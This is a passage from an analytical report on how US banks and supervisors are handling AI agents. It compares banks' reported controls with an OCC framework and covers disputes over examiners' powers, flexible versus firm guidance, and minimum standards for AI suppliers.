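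### How the banks' measures compare

Most of the measures that Reuters reported on November 23 correspond to a part of the framework. The matches below are based on subject, and neither Reuters nor the OCC made them.

| Reported measure | Closest component |
|---|---|
| Limiting the systems and activities open to agents | Defined purpose and permitted use; cybersecurity |
| Restricting credentials and using identity and access management | Cybersecurity |
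| Separating agents from other technology and isolating test environments | Cybersecurity |
| Spotting and stopping harmful activity | Performance monitoring; cybersecurity |
| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | Cybersecurity; documentation and auditability |
| Checking kill switches | Operational resilience |
| Preparing backup plans | Operational resilience |
| Limiting running time and workload | No component of its own |
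| Detecting an agent on an employee's credentials | No component of its own |

An examiner could still raise the last two, covering time and workload limits under permitted use and borrowed credentials under cybersecurity. But a bank that used the sixteen headings as a checklist might overlook both. The teams that banks set up to study the July incident also have no clear counterpart among the headings. Internal audit is the closest, but auditors usually start from the bank's own controls, while these teams started from another company's failure.

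The gaps in the other direction are larger, because nearly all the reported measures are about security and none deals with data governance, privacy, compliance or suppliers. This may only reflect what Reuters' sources were asked about. The lack of supplier measures is still striking, because the July attack began inside a company that sells models to banks. Banks may have pressed OpenAI privately or changed their contracts without telling a reporter.

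The overlap probably arose because banks, supervisors and security specialists had already reached similar views, rather than because banks were following the OCC. The OCC's framework came out only 19 days before the Reuters report, too late to have prompted much of the banks' work. JPMorganChase had published a similar list of controls for agents in July, more than three months before the framework.

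### The dispute over examiners' powers

If an examiner finds that a bank's AI loan agents run on employees' logins and that nobody has listed what the agents can access, the examiner would usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank has a problem to fix. The supervisor can take enforcement action if the bank ignores the notice.

In August, the OCC narrowed the grounds for both. ICBA's *OCC announces additional updates focusing on material risks* (2026), from a trade group for community banks, reports that the OCC revised its manuals on enforcement and on these notices alongside a joint rule with the FDIC. In its bulletin, the OCC (2026) told examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process, documentation and other nonfinancial risks. It will generally let a bank try to fix a deficiency before taking enforcement action.

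There is a reasonable case for this. Examiners have limited time, and if they spend weeks on the wording of an AI policy, they may miss bad loans, which can cause a bank to fail even if its paperwork is perfect.

With agents, though, problems often first appear in paperwork and access. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had a security alert and a message board that should not have existed, but nobody outside the company had yet reported any harm. An examiner who found something equivalent at a bank might struggle to show a material financial risk if the agent could only read loan files. Showing that risk would be much easier if the agent could send $50 million without approval. The August policy is therefore likely to matter most for agents with wide access to information and no direct control over money.

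The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to scrap their recent policies that raise the bar for criticizing banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. That concern covers both criminals who use AI against banks and anything a bank's own agent might do. Examiners can still ask questions under the policies, but banks can more easily avoid acting on what the examiners learn.

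### Flexible guidance or firmer rules

Supervisors who favor flexibility mainly cite the speed of AI development. The three people who spoke to Reuters in June said AI was advancing much faster than regulators could learn and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. They expected broad principles for now. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks, but added that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

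The argument is strong against detailed technical rules. A rule written for chatbots in 2024 would have been little help to a bank whose agents now carry out transactions. The argument is weaker against simple requirements, such as keeping a list of agents or being able to shut each one off, because these would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners already had tools for making sure AI systems operate safely, though he acknowledged that recent federal guidance had stopped short of rules. How much those tools can do depends partly on how the August limits work in practice.

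In a September letter, a group of state attorneys general called for Congress to step in. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) presents the letter as a direct challenge to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's framework, released six weeks later, partly addresses this complaint by giving federal examiners a guide that covers agents. It doesn't meet the demand for action by Congress, which could pass a law binding every bank and AI companies.

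JPMorganChase asked the Financial Stability Board for flexibility for banks and firmer expectations for their suppliers. Its letter to Bowman, who chairs the board's committee on supervisory cooperation, responded to a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI in finance. The bank asked for illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements, and said human oversight need not always mean intervening in real time. It also wanted policymakers to expect outside suppliers to maintain "baseline minimum controls" and give customers enough information to oversee the agents they buy.

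This would suit JPMorganChase because it would move some of the cost of safety to AI companies, but the bank's argument has merit. In September, the federal agencies proposed guidance on managing suppliers to replace their 2023 version. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank would then be responsible for an agent whose model it could not retrain or fully inspect.

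Minimum standards would probably help smaller banks most. JPMorganChase is a large enough customer to demand test results or advance notice of a model update, while a bank with ten branches has to accept the standard contract. The letter doesn't specify what the minimum should include. Notice of updates would be a useful start, because a bank can't retest a model it doesn't know has changed. The Financial Stability Board can't impose this on AI companies itself. Its members could expect banks to obtain such terms from their suppliers, but small banks would still have little power to get them unless suppliers had a matching duty to provide them.
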